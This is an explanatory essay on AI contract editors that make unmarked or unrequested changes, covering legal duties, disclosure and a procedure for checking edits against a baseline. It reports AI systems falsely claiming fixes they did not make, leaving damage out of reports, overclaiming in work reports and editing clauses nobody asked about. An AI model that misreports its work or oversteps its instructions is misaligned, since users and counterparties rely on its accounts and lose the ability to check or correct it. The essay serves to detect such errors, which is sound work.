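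The 4.23 percent figure is harder to turn into a prediction for a particular contract, because its definition does not give a denominator. If it is a share of the safe clauses, a contract with 50 of them would come back with about two altered. If it is a share of the agent's edits, a contract that needed a dozen edits would more often than not have no such error. The contracts were also standardised templates of at most about 1,500 words, and ChatGPT-5 wrote the list of risks for each. It may have missed some risks, so some changes counted as errors could have been sensible repairs.

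The rate could also be too low, because it does not count unnecessary edits inside risky clauses. The bakery's "places" would go uncounted if the delivery period were the risk. The test also differed from a user's normal request for a single amendment, because the system chose what to repair. Its task was closer to "make this contract safer" than to "shorten the delivery period".

### Missing and false reports

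Xu and colleagues also give an example of a false report. They asked an ordinary model, without their three-agent arrangement, to revise a clause that excuses a party from performing when events beyond its control prevent performance. The model correctly identified that the clause did not require notice to the other party. It then reported fixing the omission, but the revised clause still contained no notice requirement.

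The researchers describe the text as unchanged, but in their printed example "shall not be liable" has become "shall not be held liable for such failure". The model seems to have reported a repair that it did not make, and made a small edit that did not contribute to it. A user who relied on the report would have been wrong about both. This single example does not show how common such reports are.

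The rates of unrequested change can't fill that gap, because the model usually writes the change report itself, and the report may not match what happened to the draft. If a model adds a sentence on purpose, it can probably describe the addition afterwards. If it writes "places" while copying a clause it was supposed to leave alone, it may have no reason to mention the slip unless something compares the new draft with the old one. On this reasoning, reports would tend to cover conspicuous additions and miss copying errors, but none of these experiments tested this.

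*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) is a study of complaints from people who delegate work to AI systems. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or AI, and identified 4,367 that described at least one failure of delegation. One of their categories covers systems that exceed the authority a user gave them, and another covers systems that misrepresent what they did. An unrequested edit belongs in the first category and a false report in the second.

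Those counts do not give a failure rate. Many of the posts were not about a particular task, people are more likely to post when something has gone wrong, and the software that classified the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample. The researchers therefore asked 73 experienced users about specific scenarios. The users thought the failures they considered most severe were also the hardest to notice, and those who had never experienced a particular failure thought it harder to notice than those who had. These opinions about scenarios don't show how many altered clauses a careful user would catch.

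## Whether the rule carries over to AI editors, and who answers for their changes

The rule on unmarked changes developed between opponents, each of whom could gain by hiding an edit from the other. An AI editor works for the user and has no stake in the deal or law licence to lose, so a rule against sneaky drafting might seem irrelevant to it.

### Harm without a motive

That objection is right about part of the rule. Rules 4.1 and 8.4(c) bind lawyers, and a charge under Rule 4.1 depends on what the lawyer knew, so nobody can bring one against a program. "Deceit" and "sharp practice" also don't fit an AI editor that changes "pays for" to "places" while copying clause 4, because there may be no plan behind the edit.

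But the mill is harmed whether the baker hid the word or a program miscopied it, because either way the mill relies on the unmarked sentence and ships flour on credit. The authorities already apply parts of the rule to people who began with no bad motive, such as the California lawyer whose redline accidentally left out a change and the patent applicant who forgets to mark an edit.

Because an AI editor has no motive to alter the terms, its user may be even more exposed to unmarked changes than the other party is. The mill knows that the bakery wants better terms, so it has some reason to check the bakery's drafts. The baker has no such reason to suspect her own software. Its mistakes also don't consistently favour either side, so she can't guess where to look for them, and some will favour the mill.

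A better objection is that people can rely on unmarked text only if something has led them to. Douglas Hennig could expect marks because Lance Ahearn's side had highlighted its earlier changes. A baker who pastes a contract into a chatbot and gets an edited version back has been told nothing about the sentences she didn't mention. The error rates researchers published in 2026 arguably give her good reason to distrust those sentences.

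This objection seems correct for an AI editor that returns only a clean copy. The baker isn't told what changed, but she isn't misled, and she can run a comparison. The objection fails once the AI editor also returns tracked changes or a change report, because either one encourages her to read only the listed edits. It also fails if she asked for a shorter delivery period "and nothing else", because a draft returned as finished appears to follow that instruction.

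A full account of changes also matters between people on the same side, and an AI editor is more like a junior lawyer working for a partner than like opposing counsel. The junior lawyer tells the partner what he changed in her draft because she will send it out under her own name. If he altered the payment clause, "you didn't ask" would be a poor excuse for not telling her.

So the practical parts of the rule carry over to an AI editor, which should show every change, however trivial it seems, and correct an omission as soon as it finds one. Blame and discipline fall on the people who use the software, not on the software itself, and any inquiry into who knew what is also about those people.

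### What the user sees and what the counterparty sees

An AI editor's changes call for two disclosures. The AI editor should show the user everything it changed in the file she gave it. The user should show the counterparty every difference between the draft she sends and the last version they both hold. Neither disclosure can replace the other, because each compares the draft with a different earlier version.

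Suppose the mill's last draft promises delivery within 30 days to the rear entrance. In her working copy, the baker has already changed this to 25 days and the side entrance. She asks the AI editor to make it 20 days. It does, but also changes "side" back to "rear".

| Term | Mill's last draft | Baker's working copy | Draft from the AI editor | Change report to the baker | Redline to the mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
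| Delivery period | 30 days | 25 days | 20 days | 25 to 20 | 30 to 20 |
| Place of delivery | Rear entrance | Side entrance | Rear entrance | Side to rear | No mark |

The redline is accurate, and the mill has no complaint because it gets its own words back. But the baker has lost a proposal she meant to make, and comparing the contract with the mill's draft won't show that. The report to her therefore has to include more than the redline does. It should also cover things no redline would show, such as a requested edit the AI editor couldn't make or a guess about which of two clauses she meant.

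The report may also contain reasons. A note such as "Shortened to 20 days because the bakery can store only three weeks' flour; 25 would be acceptable" is useful to the baker, but would weaken the bakery's bargaining position if the mill read it. The mill should see that 30 became 20, but a negotiator generally has no duty to volunteer her reasons or her fallback position. The Illinois committee similarly thought that the worker's lawyer could disclose the narrower wording of the retyped release without disclosing the second injury. A party can keep the reason for an edit private but has to show the other side the edit itself, and recording it only in a private note does not count as showing it.

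Notes that the mill never sees may still end up in court. Legal 500's *The Risk Radar* (2026) describes *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal court in New York refused to protect about 31 documents that recorded a suspect's use of a public AI system. The court relied heavily on the provider's privacy policies, which allowed the provider to keep what users typed and share it with others. A federal court in Michigan was more protective in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, holding that a litigant who used ChatGPT had not given up the protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, because AI systems are "tools, not persons". Both disputes concerned legal proceedings, so a baker's notes on an ordinary negotiation, made without a lawyer or an expected lawsuit, probably have a weaker claim to protection than the material in either case.

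Neither disclosure requires the user to say that an AI system did the editing. The mill needs to know which words changed, and it can judge the changes without knowing who made them.

### Electronic agents under American law

Most American states have had rules since the early 2000s for software that makes contracts. The rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, the Act's official comment treats the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for what it does.

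Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or read the resulting terms. If the mill and the bakery let their AI systems trade drafts overnight and accept one, both businesses may be bound. The section leaves the terms of that contract to ordinary contract law, so it doesn't settle whether they include an unmarked change. It also has little bearing on the more usual case, in which people on both sides review and sign the final draft.

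Section 10 deals with changes and errors that occur when the parties transmit records to each other. It has three main parts.

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting changes and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of a change that the other would have caught by following it too.
- An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the result if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what she received, and not have benefited from it.
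- In other cases, the parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake, apply.

The first part could help the mill. Suppose the two sides agree that whoever sends a draft will first run a comparison and attach it. The bakery skips this step and sends the AI editor's tracked changes, which don't show the new word "places". If a comparison counts as a detection procedure, which seems likely, the mill can argue that the new word has no effect.

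It is unclear whether an AI editor's change counts as an error in "transmission". The official comment gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer system changes the order to 1,000. An AI editor that revises a draft and sends it in one step closely resembles that system. If a person opens the revised draft before sending it, the error arguably occurred before transmission, and the general law of mistake would apply instead.

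The second part covers mistakes in dealing with the other side's system. It would protect a baker who types 5,000 sacks instead of 500 on the mill's automated order page, but it doesn't protect her from her own AI editor.

### Whose knowledge counted in *Quoine v B2C2*

The law of mistake often depends on what the other party knew, a test that is hard to apply when a program did the work. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades.

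B2C2 traded on Quoine's platform with software that set its own prices. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, in case the platform had too few orders to supply a price. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update several of its systems, and the platform ran short of orders. It then began closing out other customers' positions and buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 should have known this.

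Singapore law has two versions of this defence. At common law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. In equity, a court can set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

The programs on both sides were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The court reasoned that such a program does only what it was written to do, so it looked to the programmer's knowledge and asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the price into the software, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it. It also asked whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

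Knowledge gained after Boonen finished programming would also have counted if he, or whoever ran the program, had learned of a mistake before the trades took place and let the program run in order to profit. But an email he sent the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown" came too late to show what he knew when the contracts formed.

The majority found that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, so the defence failed. Lord Mance, the only judge to dissent, would have let a court set the trades aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong, even if this became obvious only afterwards.

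*Quoine* isn't binding in American courts, and its reasoning fits AI editors imperfectly. A language model's output can vary between runs, and no engineer at its developer chose the word "places" for a flour contract. If a court asked what the programmer knew about the change, the answer would therefore almost always be nothing. The court's reference to the person running the program is more useful, because the user gives the instruction, receives the draft and decides whether to send it.

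Another difference from *Quoine* is the kind of mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the buyers in that case were mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about a term of the contract. A mill that thinks clause 4 still contains the words "pays for" is mistaken about a term.

### When the user ordered the hidden change

Suppose the baker tells her AI editor to change "pays for" to "places" and to leave the change out of the redline. The editor does both, and the mill signs the contract.

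The law on what she did is largely settled. She knew the text had changed and deliberately led the mill to think otherwise, much as John Hand did with his release, and the mill can seek fraud remedies or reformation. The fact that a program did the typing should not matter. This is a straightforward inference from UETA's comment and *Quoine*, which both focus on a person rather than the program. A lawyer who gave the same instruction would violate Rule 8.4(c) and, if the change was material, Rule 4.1(a). If the AI system kept a record of the instruction, it could be as damaging as Hand's affidavit.

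A vaguer instruction is harder to classify. If the baker asks the AI editor to "improve our payment terms wherever the mill is unlikely to notice" and never checks its changes, she doesn't know about "places" in particular. Under *Quoine*, anticipating the type of mistake and setting out to exploit it can be enough. An American court might well agree, since she knew that the redline she sent was incomplete, but this is an inference.

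No conduct rule governs whether the AI editor should obey. Its developer could reasonably hold it to the limit that applies to a lawyer with a dishonest client. The bakery may propose any payment term it likes, so the AI editor can make the change, but the editor should refuse to produce a redline that hides the change.

### When the user never noticed

Now suppose the baker asks only for 20 days, but the AI editor also writes "places" and leaves that change off the redline. Neither side notices before signing.

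Nobody knew of the change, so a claim of fraud should fail. But the mill is in a better position than if the bakery's lawyer had chosen "places" herself, because the baker and the mill both thought clause 4 still read "pays for".

Courts have long reformed documents that misstate a deal because of a mistake both sides shared. If the earlier drafts show that the parties had settled on "pays for", the mill has a good argument for restoring those words. A court would presumably treat an AI editor's slip the same way, since there seems to be little reason to treat a program's copying error differently from a typist's.

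The main obstacle may be proving what the baker intended, because once she sees that "places" saves her money, she may claim she always wanted it. Her original instruction, "change 30 to 20 and nothing else", would be the best evidence against her. She could rely on the same record if the slip had favoured the mill, so both sides have a reason to want users to keep their instructions.

Suppose instead that the change report listed "places" and the baker never opened it. If the law treated the AI editor as her agent in the full sense, it would normally treat her as knowing what the agent knew, including every edit in its records. Courts that regard AI systems as tools are unlikely to go that far, although *Warner* concerned a different question. The safer test is what she herself knew or avoided knowing. In Singapore, shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as actual knowledge, so a baker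 who left the report closed because she suspected what it contained would be treated as knowing of the change. A baker who was merely too busy to open it probably would not be, at least at common law.

Even a baker who has read the report may assume that the redline shows the edit, as the haulier's finance director may have done. The mill would have to prove that the baker knew the mill was mistaken about the text.

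### When the user found out and kept silent

In the last case, the baker sends the draft in good faith, reads the change report that evening, and finds "places" in it. She also sees that the redline doesn't show the edit, but she says nothing.

If the mill has not yet signed, her position is close to that of the California lawyer who discovered that his redline was defective. Under the Restatement, her silence can count as a false assertion, a well-established principle, though states differ on the details. *Quoine* supports the same conclusion, because knowledge gained before the contract forms still counts. Applying these authorities to an edit that began as a software error is an inference, but the error's innocent origin shouldn't matter once she decides to profit from it.

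If the mill has already signed, her later silence can't have induced it to sign, and it doesn't make an honest negotiation fraudulent. The mill can still argue that both sides were mistaken when they signed, whatever she did next. Demanding flour on credit under a word she never chose would be risky, since courts consider fairness when they grant reformation.

In a larger business, the person who reads the report may not be the one who signs. Suppose the baker's assistant runs the AI editor, notices "places" and doesn't mention it. The law generally attributes to a business what its employees learn in doing their jobs, so the bakery probably can't rely on the baker's ignorance. The mill would still have to show that someone at the bakery knew the mill had been misled.

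### What lawyers must check

Before any dispute arises, a lawyer who uses an AI editor has a duty of competence under Model Rule 1.1, which includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the existing rules to generative AI. Under that opinion, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what her tool can and can't do, and how much she must check depends on the tool and the task. If an AI editor has rewritten a long contract from start to finish, reading only the clause she asked it to change is unlikely to be enough.

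Model Rule 5.3 covers help from people who are not lawyers. Under Opinion 512, managers should have clear policies on AI and train their staff to use it. Rule 5.3 also makes a lawyer responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she orders or knowingly ratifies it, or if she supervises the assistant and learns of the misconduct in time to prevent the harm but does nothing. The rule was written for people, so it applies more naturally to a paralegal who runs an AI editor than to the software. Still, its conditions fit the cases above fairly well. A lawyer who orders the omission is responsible for it, and so is one who discovers it in time and lets the draft go out. A lawyer who never knew about the omission may still have failed in her duty to supervise.

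California has gone furthest in writing new law. Its governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), lawyers who use generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors in anything they use. They must tell the court if they used it for a document they file, but they need only consider disclosing its use in material they provide to the public.

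The duty to verify fits citations better than contracts. A lawyer can check a citation for accuracy, but "places" makes a good sentence and is wrong only because nobody asked for it. She should assume that the duty covers such edits, though the courts have yet to interpret the statute. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) notes that she also may not enter confidential information into a system unless only she and authorised people bound to secrecy can access it, which may rule out editing confidential contracts in some public chatbots.

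The state's Supreme Court started a separate project in August 2025, which led to proposed changes to the state's conduct rules. *Califonia Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC) CAll for Coments* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the first version. A new comment to rule 1.1 would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output". Read literally, that would have meant verifying every clause an AI editor returned.

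The committee softened this in June. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of using AI, including inputs and outputs, but would expressly require them to verify only cited authorities. The committee left unchanged the proposed comment to rule 5.3, which would add AI to the matters on which lawyers must instruct and supervise their assistants. The second comment period closed on 6 August 2026. The amendments won't bind anyone unless the state's Supreme Court adopts them.

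The blog post also notes that the first version requires candour to the client and the court, but not to opposing counsel. The June version mentions other parties only in connection with citations. A California lawyer who forwards an AI editor's incomplete redline will therefore find more guidance in the 2013 opinion on defective redlines than in the new proposals.

Supervision is harder when an AI system also sends the draft, because the edited version may go out before a lawyer reads it. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticizes the proposed rules for not mentioning agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps with little human involvement, although the court had asked about it. The State Bar of California's non-binding *Generative AI Practical Guidance* does cover these systems, and says that supervision and verification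 become more important as a system's autonomy increases. WilmerHale reports that, under the guidance, such systems may not act in a representative capacity without meaningful review by a lawyer.

Other bars are setting similar limits. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed opinion that would bar AI agents from negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. ynet's *אסור לתת לסוכני AI לנהל לכם את התיק* reports that, under the Israel Bar ethics committee's rules, an AI agent may not serve binding documents or act towards a third party without adequate human supervision and approval. It may carry out technical tasks that are limited, documented and reversible, if a person has already decided on them. It seems, then, that an agent could change 30 to 20 in a working copy but would need a lawyer's approval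 before emailing the result to the mill.

Courts have so far shown little patience with lawyers who blame the software. In *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche*, which WilmerHale also discusses, lawyers filed briefs in the Ninth Circuit that cited nonexistent cases, then denied using AI and called the errors typographical. The court sanctioned them in 2026, explaining that it did so because they had breached duties that apply however a lawyer prepares her papers, not because they had used AI. Those duties concern court filings, so the case applies to contract drafts only by analogy. But a lawyer who knows that her AI editor altered a clause should not tell the mill it was a typing error, because she would be making a false statement herself.

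## A procedure for showing and testing an AI editor's changes

A user can find out what an AI editor changed, without relying on its own account, by comparing the draft it returns with the draft she gave it, much as a careful negotiator checks another person's edits. She can then judge each difference against what she asked for. It is harder to decide what to do about differences she did not expect.

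### The steps

1. Save an untouched copy of the draft before the AI editor opens it, along with the last version the other side holds if that is a different file. Without this baseline, nobody can reconstruct what changed. It costs nothing except some care over file names.

2. Record the instruction word for word, number each request, and quote the sentences to change. End with "change nothing else". The record gives the later steps something to check against, and quoting the target should reduce stray edits, as it did in the contract tests by Xu and colleagues. The cost is a few minutes of deciding exactly what to ask for.

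3. Have the AI editor submit specific replacements, each tied to a numbered request, and let ordinary software apply them. This prevents copying errors in clauses that nobody wanted to change. It requires suitable software, and it works better for a few amendments than for a complete redraft.

4. Compare the result with the baseline in a program that does not use the AI model. This catches changes that the AI editor missed or misdescribed. It takes a few minutes, and it covers only the kinds of change that the program's settings include.

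5. Match each difference to the instruction. This separates the edits nobody asked for from the rest, which a comparison program can't do, and it also reveals requests that the AI editor failed to carry out. On a long redline this is the most expensive step, because a person has to read every mark.

6. Restore the old words wherever a difference has no basis in the instruction, or ask the user about it if it might be an improvement. This keeps accidental terms out of the draft. Restoring everything without asking is quicker but throws away the occasional good suggestion.

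7. Get the user's decision on the complete list. Every change in the draft is then one that somebody with authority has chosen. The draft has to wait until she answers, which defeats some of the purpose of an AI system that sends documents by itself.

8. Make the counterparty's redline by comparing the final file with the last version both sides hold. This prevents an earlier redline from going out with a later draft, at the price of a second comparison.

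For a single short edit, this procedure is more trouble than it is worth. A baker who only wants to change 30 to 20 can open the file and type the new number.

If the baseline still contains tracked changes, an AI editor may not read them as a person would. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) reports a scan of 6,462 Word files containing policies and procedures. Tracked changes appeared in 40 of them, and the researchers' earlier scans had missed these because two common ways of extracting text from a Word file don't reach tracked deletions. Another 35 files contained text struck through by hand, which can look like live text once software removes the formatting. The user should therefore keep the original file unchanged and give the AI editor a copy in which she has accepted or rejected every tracked change.

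### Edits that must quote the old text

In an *anchored edit*, the AI editor quotes the words to be replaced (the anchor) and supplies new ones. Ordinary software then finds the quoted words and replaces them.

The anchor has to be long enough to identify one passage. If the flour contract says "30 days" in both its delivery clause and its termination clause, an instruction to replace "30 days" could alter either. The longer anchor "The Mill shall deliver each order within 30 days" probably occurs only once. *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) points out this ambiguity and proposes models that select a position in the text instead of quoting it, though a quotation is easier for a person to check.

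In *FilingLoop*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used anchored edits in a test on corporate filings. They reconstructed 380 rounds of review from the SEC's public archive, involving 96 companies, most of which were preparing for an initial public offering. One AI agent played the SEC's reviewer and looked for gaps in the filing. Another played the company's lawyer, who answered the reviewer's comments and revised the text. The median filing was about 112,000 words long, so rewriting it in full for every round would have been slow as well as risky.

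The agent playing the lawyer could edit the filing only by submitting, for each edit, the exact text to find, the replacement, and the IDs of the comments that prompted it. Its instructions required the quoted text to be at least five words long and to occur exactly once. The controlling software allowed differences in spacing but rejected any quotation it couldn't find or found more than once, and gave the agent the reason. The agent could then try a longer quotation. To insert a paragraph, the agent quoted the preceding sentence and repeated it at the start of the replacement.

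The comment IDs are as useful as the quotations. Under a similar rule, an AI editor would have to submit a replacement sentence to shorten the notice period in the flour contract and name the request behind it, and no request would match that change. The software also records which edits it accepted, so the user can catch an agent that claims to have made an edit the software refused.

The study doesn't show how many errors anchoring prevents, because every agent worked under the same rule. The agents met 24.28 percent of 6,099 requirements drawn from the SEC's real comments. The share rose to 27.96 percent when another AI system used the scores from each batch of tasks to rewrite the agents' guidance. Most of the failures had nothing to do with editing. Even with the improved guidance, the reviewing agent never raised the concern behind 3,851 of the unmet requirements. It raised the concern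 behind the other 543, but the revised filing or reply still fell short.

The study's audit of harmful revisions is more relevant to contracts. An AI grader looked for edits that added unsupported claims, introduced contradictions or damaged a sound passage. It found at least one in 5.8 percent of the audited tasks under the original guidance and 4.5 percent under the improved guidance, a difference of about five tasks. The software had to accept an edit before it reached the filing, so the harmful ones had presumably passed its checks. The agent's instructions included a warning that a successful anchor check does not establish that an edit is correct. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often their grader agreed with people, so these rates are rough.

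Robinson found a similar gap between edits that run and edits that are right. The study's largest models, with about 1.4 billion parameters, tried to repair passages that software had deliberately corrupted. About 91 percent of their edit instructions ran properly, but only about 5 percent restored the original text exactly. Commercial models are much larger and should do better. But an anchor only puts the edit in the right place, so someone still has to read the new words.

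A correct edit can also leave a contradiction elsewhere. In an earlier run of FilingLoop, the agents' guidance came to include applying the planned edits to a copy and searching the whole draft for the old wording and figures. In a later task, the agent found that a filing contradicted itself about whether the company would use a longer timetable for adopting new accounting standards. It corrected the mistaken passage and changed the accounting note to match. After deleting clause 7 of a contract, an AI editor can similarly search for "clause 7".

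Those follow-up edits need checking too. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a system that tracks dependencies between passages so that it can update them together, and warns that errors may spread undetected through the same dependencies.

### Comparing outside the model

Asking the AI editor to check its own draft should not replace the comparison program, because a model may describe the text it expects instead of the text in the file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to decide whether to approve a file containing a defective mathematical proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the defective step in its correct form without mentioning the change. The paper suggests, only as an interpretation, that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of it. An AI editor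 might similarly read "15 days' notice" and report the more familiar 30.

An AI editor may also stop before it writes a report. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers 739 trials in which an agent damaged a database. In 123 of them the agent left no final report, nearly always because it had used up its allowed turns. In at least 26 of the other 616, the agent's report missed or denied the damage. Comparing the files from before and after the agent's work would not have depended on its memory or on whether it finished.

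The change report should list the differences between the two files, not everything the AI editor did along the way. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) looked at 5,115 sessions in which AI agents had reported on their own work. On average, the reports mentioned only 9.4 percent of the agents' actions. This is partly because the median session had 59 actions, and a report on all of them would have been as long as the log. A user of an AI editor does not need such a log, because it would include actions that left her contract unchanged, such as rewriting a sentence four times and then restoring the original words.

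The model can still explain the differences that the comparison finds, as long as it doesn't claim more than the comparison established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a narrow test of a plugin, using a stand-in for one of the programs involved, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The user's next attempt hung. "Everything else is unchanged" is a similar overstatement if the comparison skipped formatting. In that case, the AI editor should write, "A comparison of the text found 11 differences. It did not cover formatting."

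### Accepting and rejecting changes by ID

Once the user has decided which changes to keep, accepting or rejecting the marks in the comparison is safer than asking the AI editor to write out the contract again. Rewriting it would give the editor another chance to miscopy any clause.

*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent studies another's attempts at computer tasks and writes software to help it. One of the resulting tools, docx_redlines, lists the tracked changes in a Word file and accepts or rejects only those whose IDs the agent gives it.

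The researchers tried the tool on a news article with suggested edits from two editors. Without the tool, an agent spent about a dozen steps rebuilding the file's underlying code by hand, and at one point wrote invalid code for the comments. With the tool, an agent accepted eight changes and rejected six in one step. The tool confirmed both totals and reported that six changes remained, so the user would not have to rely on the agent's claim that it had finished. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the tool, and nobody graded either attempt, so it doesn't show whether the agent accepted the right eight changes.

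A user who works this way should watch for replaced words, which Word records as a deletion and a separate insertion. If the AI editor rejects the insertion of "15" but accepts the deletion of "30", the contract will require "days' notice" with no number.

### Three requests and eleven changes

Suppose the baker has received a new draft from the mill and hasn't edited it yet, so the same file is the baseline for her own check and for the redline she will send. She gives an AI editor three requests:

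1. In clause 4, shorten the delivery period from 30 days to 20.
2. Delete clause 7, which obliges the bakery to buy all its flour from the mill. Write "Not used" in its place, so that the later clauses keep their numbers.
3. In clause 9, give the bakery 14 days instead of 10 to report damp flour.

She adds "change nothing else". The AI editor rewrites the whole contract and reports five changes: the three she requested and the removal of two references to clause 7. It says it made no others. A comparison with the mill's draft finds 11 changes, counting a deleted word and its replacement as one. Without that comparison, the report would look complete, because it covers her requests and two sensible consequences of them.

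The corrected report puts the most important surprises first:

| Clause | Mill's draft | AI editor's draft | Basis | Baker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Either party may end the contract on 30 days' notice | 15 days' notice | None | Restore |
| 6 | Deliver "to the rear entrance of the Bakery" | "to the Bakery" | None | Restore |
| 13 | "Confidential Information" | "confidential information" | None | Restore |
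| 4 | Deliver within 30 days | 20 days | Request 1 | Keep |
| 7 | Bakery buys all its flour from the mill | "Not used" | Request 2 | Keep |
| 9 | 10 days to report damp flour | 14 days | Request 3 | Keep |
| 3 | "Subject to clause 7, the Bakery may order" | "The Bakery may order" | Needed for request 2 | Keep |
| 16 | "Clauses 7, 11 and 13 continue" | "Clauses 11 and 13 continue" | Needed for request 2 | Keep |
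| 10 | "in the event that" | "if" | None | Restore |
| 17 | "forty-eight (48) hours" | "48 hours" | None | Restore |
| 14 | "recieves" | "receives" | None | Keep |

The edits to clauses 3 and 16 count as necessary because undoing them would leave the contract referring to an obligation that no longer exists. The baker could not defend the edit to clause 18 that way, and it would let the mill stop supplying her on half the notice she expected. The lower-case letters in clause 13 could also matter, since they may mean that a term no longer has its defined meaning.

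She keeps the corrected spelling in clause 14, although she didn't ask for it. It is now her own proposal, so she has to show it to the mill like any other.

After she rejects the five unwanted changes, a new comparison between the final file and the mill's draft should find six. This is the redline she sends:

| Clause | Redline |
|---|---|
| 3 | [deleted: Subject to clause 7, the] [inserted: The] Bakery may order flour in any quantity. |
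| 4 | The Mill shall deliver each order within [deleted: 30] [inserted: 20] days after the Bakery pays for it. |
| 7 | [deleted: The Bakery shall buy all its flour from the Mill.] [inserted: Not used.] |
| 9 | The Bakery shall report damp flour within [deleted: 10] [inserted: 14] days after delivery. |
| 14 | A notice takes effect when the other party [deleted: recieves] [inserted: receives] it. |
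| 16 | Clauses [deleted: 7,] 11 and 13 continue after this contract ends. |

Her covering email could say: "I attach a clean copy and a redline against your draft of 3 March. We propose a shorter delivery period (clause 4), an end to exclusivity (clause 7) and more time to report damp flour (clause 9). The other three changes remove references to clause 7 and correct a spelling." She doesn't need to mention the five passages she restored. She should keep the longer report for her own records, since it shows which terms she chose.

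If she had sent the AI editor's draft with an email based on its report, the mill would have received six changes that the email didn't mention. One of them would have helped the mill at her expense.

### Long redlines

An AI editor asked to "bring this contract into our house style" might make 214 changes. If its report lists them all in clause order, a reader could miss a change to the notice period on the report's ninth page. The report should include every change but put those most likely to matter first.

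The simplest safeguard is to state the total number of changes. If the comparison finds 214, the report can begin, "214 changes: 9 may affect money, deadlines or rights; 31 reword a sentence; 174 affect only spelling, punctuation or layout." The three groups must add up to 214, and the user should be able to open each one. An AI model can sort the changes, because a change it puts in the wrong group is still on the list.

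Simple software rules can correct some of the model's misjudgments. The software could move to the top any change that touches a number, date, name or defined term, or words such as "not", "shall" and "may". In the flour contract, this would catch the changes to the notice period and the definition of confidential information. It would also catch the harmless edit to "forty-eight (48) hours" and miss the change about the rear entrance. The rules therefore help reviewers decide what to read first, but they don't identify every material change.

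Repeated edits can share an entry. "Purchaser becomes Bakery in 63 places" is easier to read than 63 separate lines, as long as the entry lists the clauses and includes only that exact replacement. The user should skim the list, since one of the 63 might be part of another company's name.

The redline for the counterparty stays in document order because their lawyer will read it alongside the contract. The covering email can list the changes in order of importance, but the user should first remove her private reasons for them.

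### Acceptance tests

A business that plans to use an AI editor on many contracts can first test it on samples. If the instruction specifies exact replacements, the tester knows what the finished file should look like, so software can find every departure. A request such as "make clause 4 clearer" has many acceptable results, so a person has to classify the differences.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Result for the flour contract | Target |
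|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported changes | Differences that the AI editor's report leaves out | 6 | 0 |
| Unrequested changes per document | Differences that nobody requested and no request made necessary | 6 | A low limit, set before the test |
| Reported changes that did not occur | Entries in the report with no matching difference | 0 | 0 |

Zero is a realistic target for unreported changes, because software can list the changes by comparing the two versions, so that the model adds only the explanations. Any omission then points to a fault in the software or its settings. Unrequested changes are harder to eliminate, and people may disagree about which ones a request made necessary. They also do less harm if the user sees them all.

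The tester should also count the requests that the AI editor failed to carry out. Otherwise, an editor that returned the contract untouched with an empty report would get a perfect score.

AI systems may fairly often report work they did not do. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests AI systems that build and modify other agents. In one setting, researchers compared the finished agents' claims with their logs and output and found at least one contradiction in 13 of 33 runs. Those agents were not editing contracts, and a single case with a contradiction was enough for a run to count, so the figure is a reason to run the test but does not predict the result.

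Testers can separate requested from unrequested changes as Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) did in *WordInferBench*. They asked AI agents to change the formatting of one item in a real Word document, such as a table or heading. One score covered whether the agent had formatted that item correctly. Another covered everything else their software could compare, and the agent passed only if none of it had changed. Formatting a picture perfectly on page 1 therefore could not make up for damaging a table on page 9.

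Their results also show why pass marks should be realistic. Even with instructions that spelled out every formatting change, the best agent got the item completely right in only 62.9 percent of tasks. People who did the same tasks in Word scored 50 percent. Formatting is a different skill from revising a clause, but a business could usefully give its own staff the same test before it rejects an AI editor for making mistakes.

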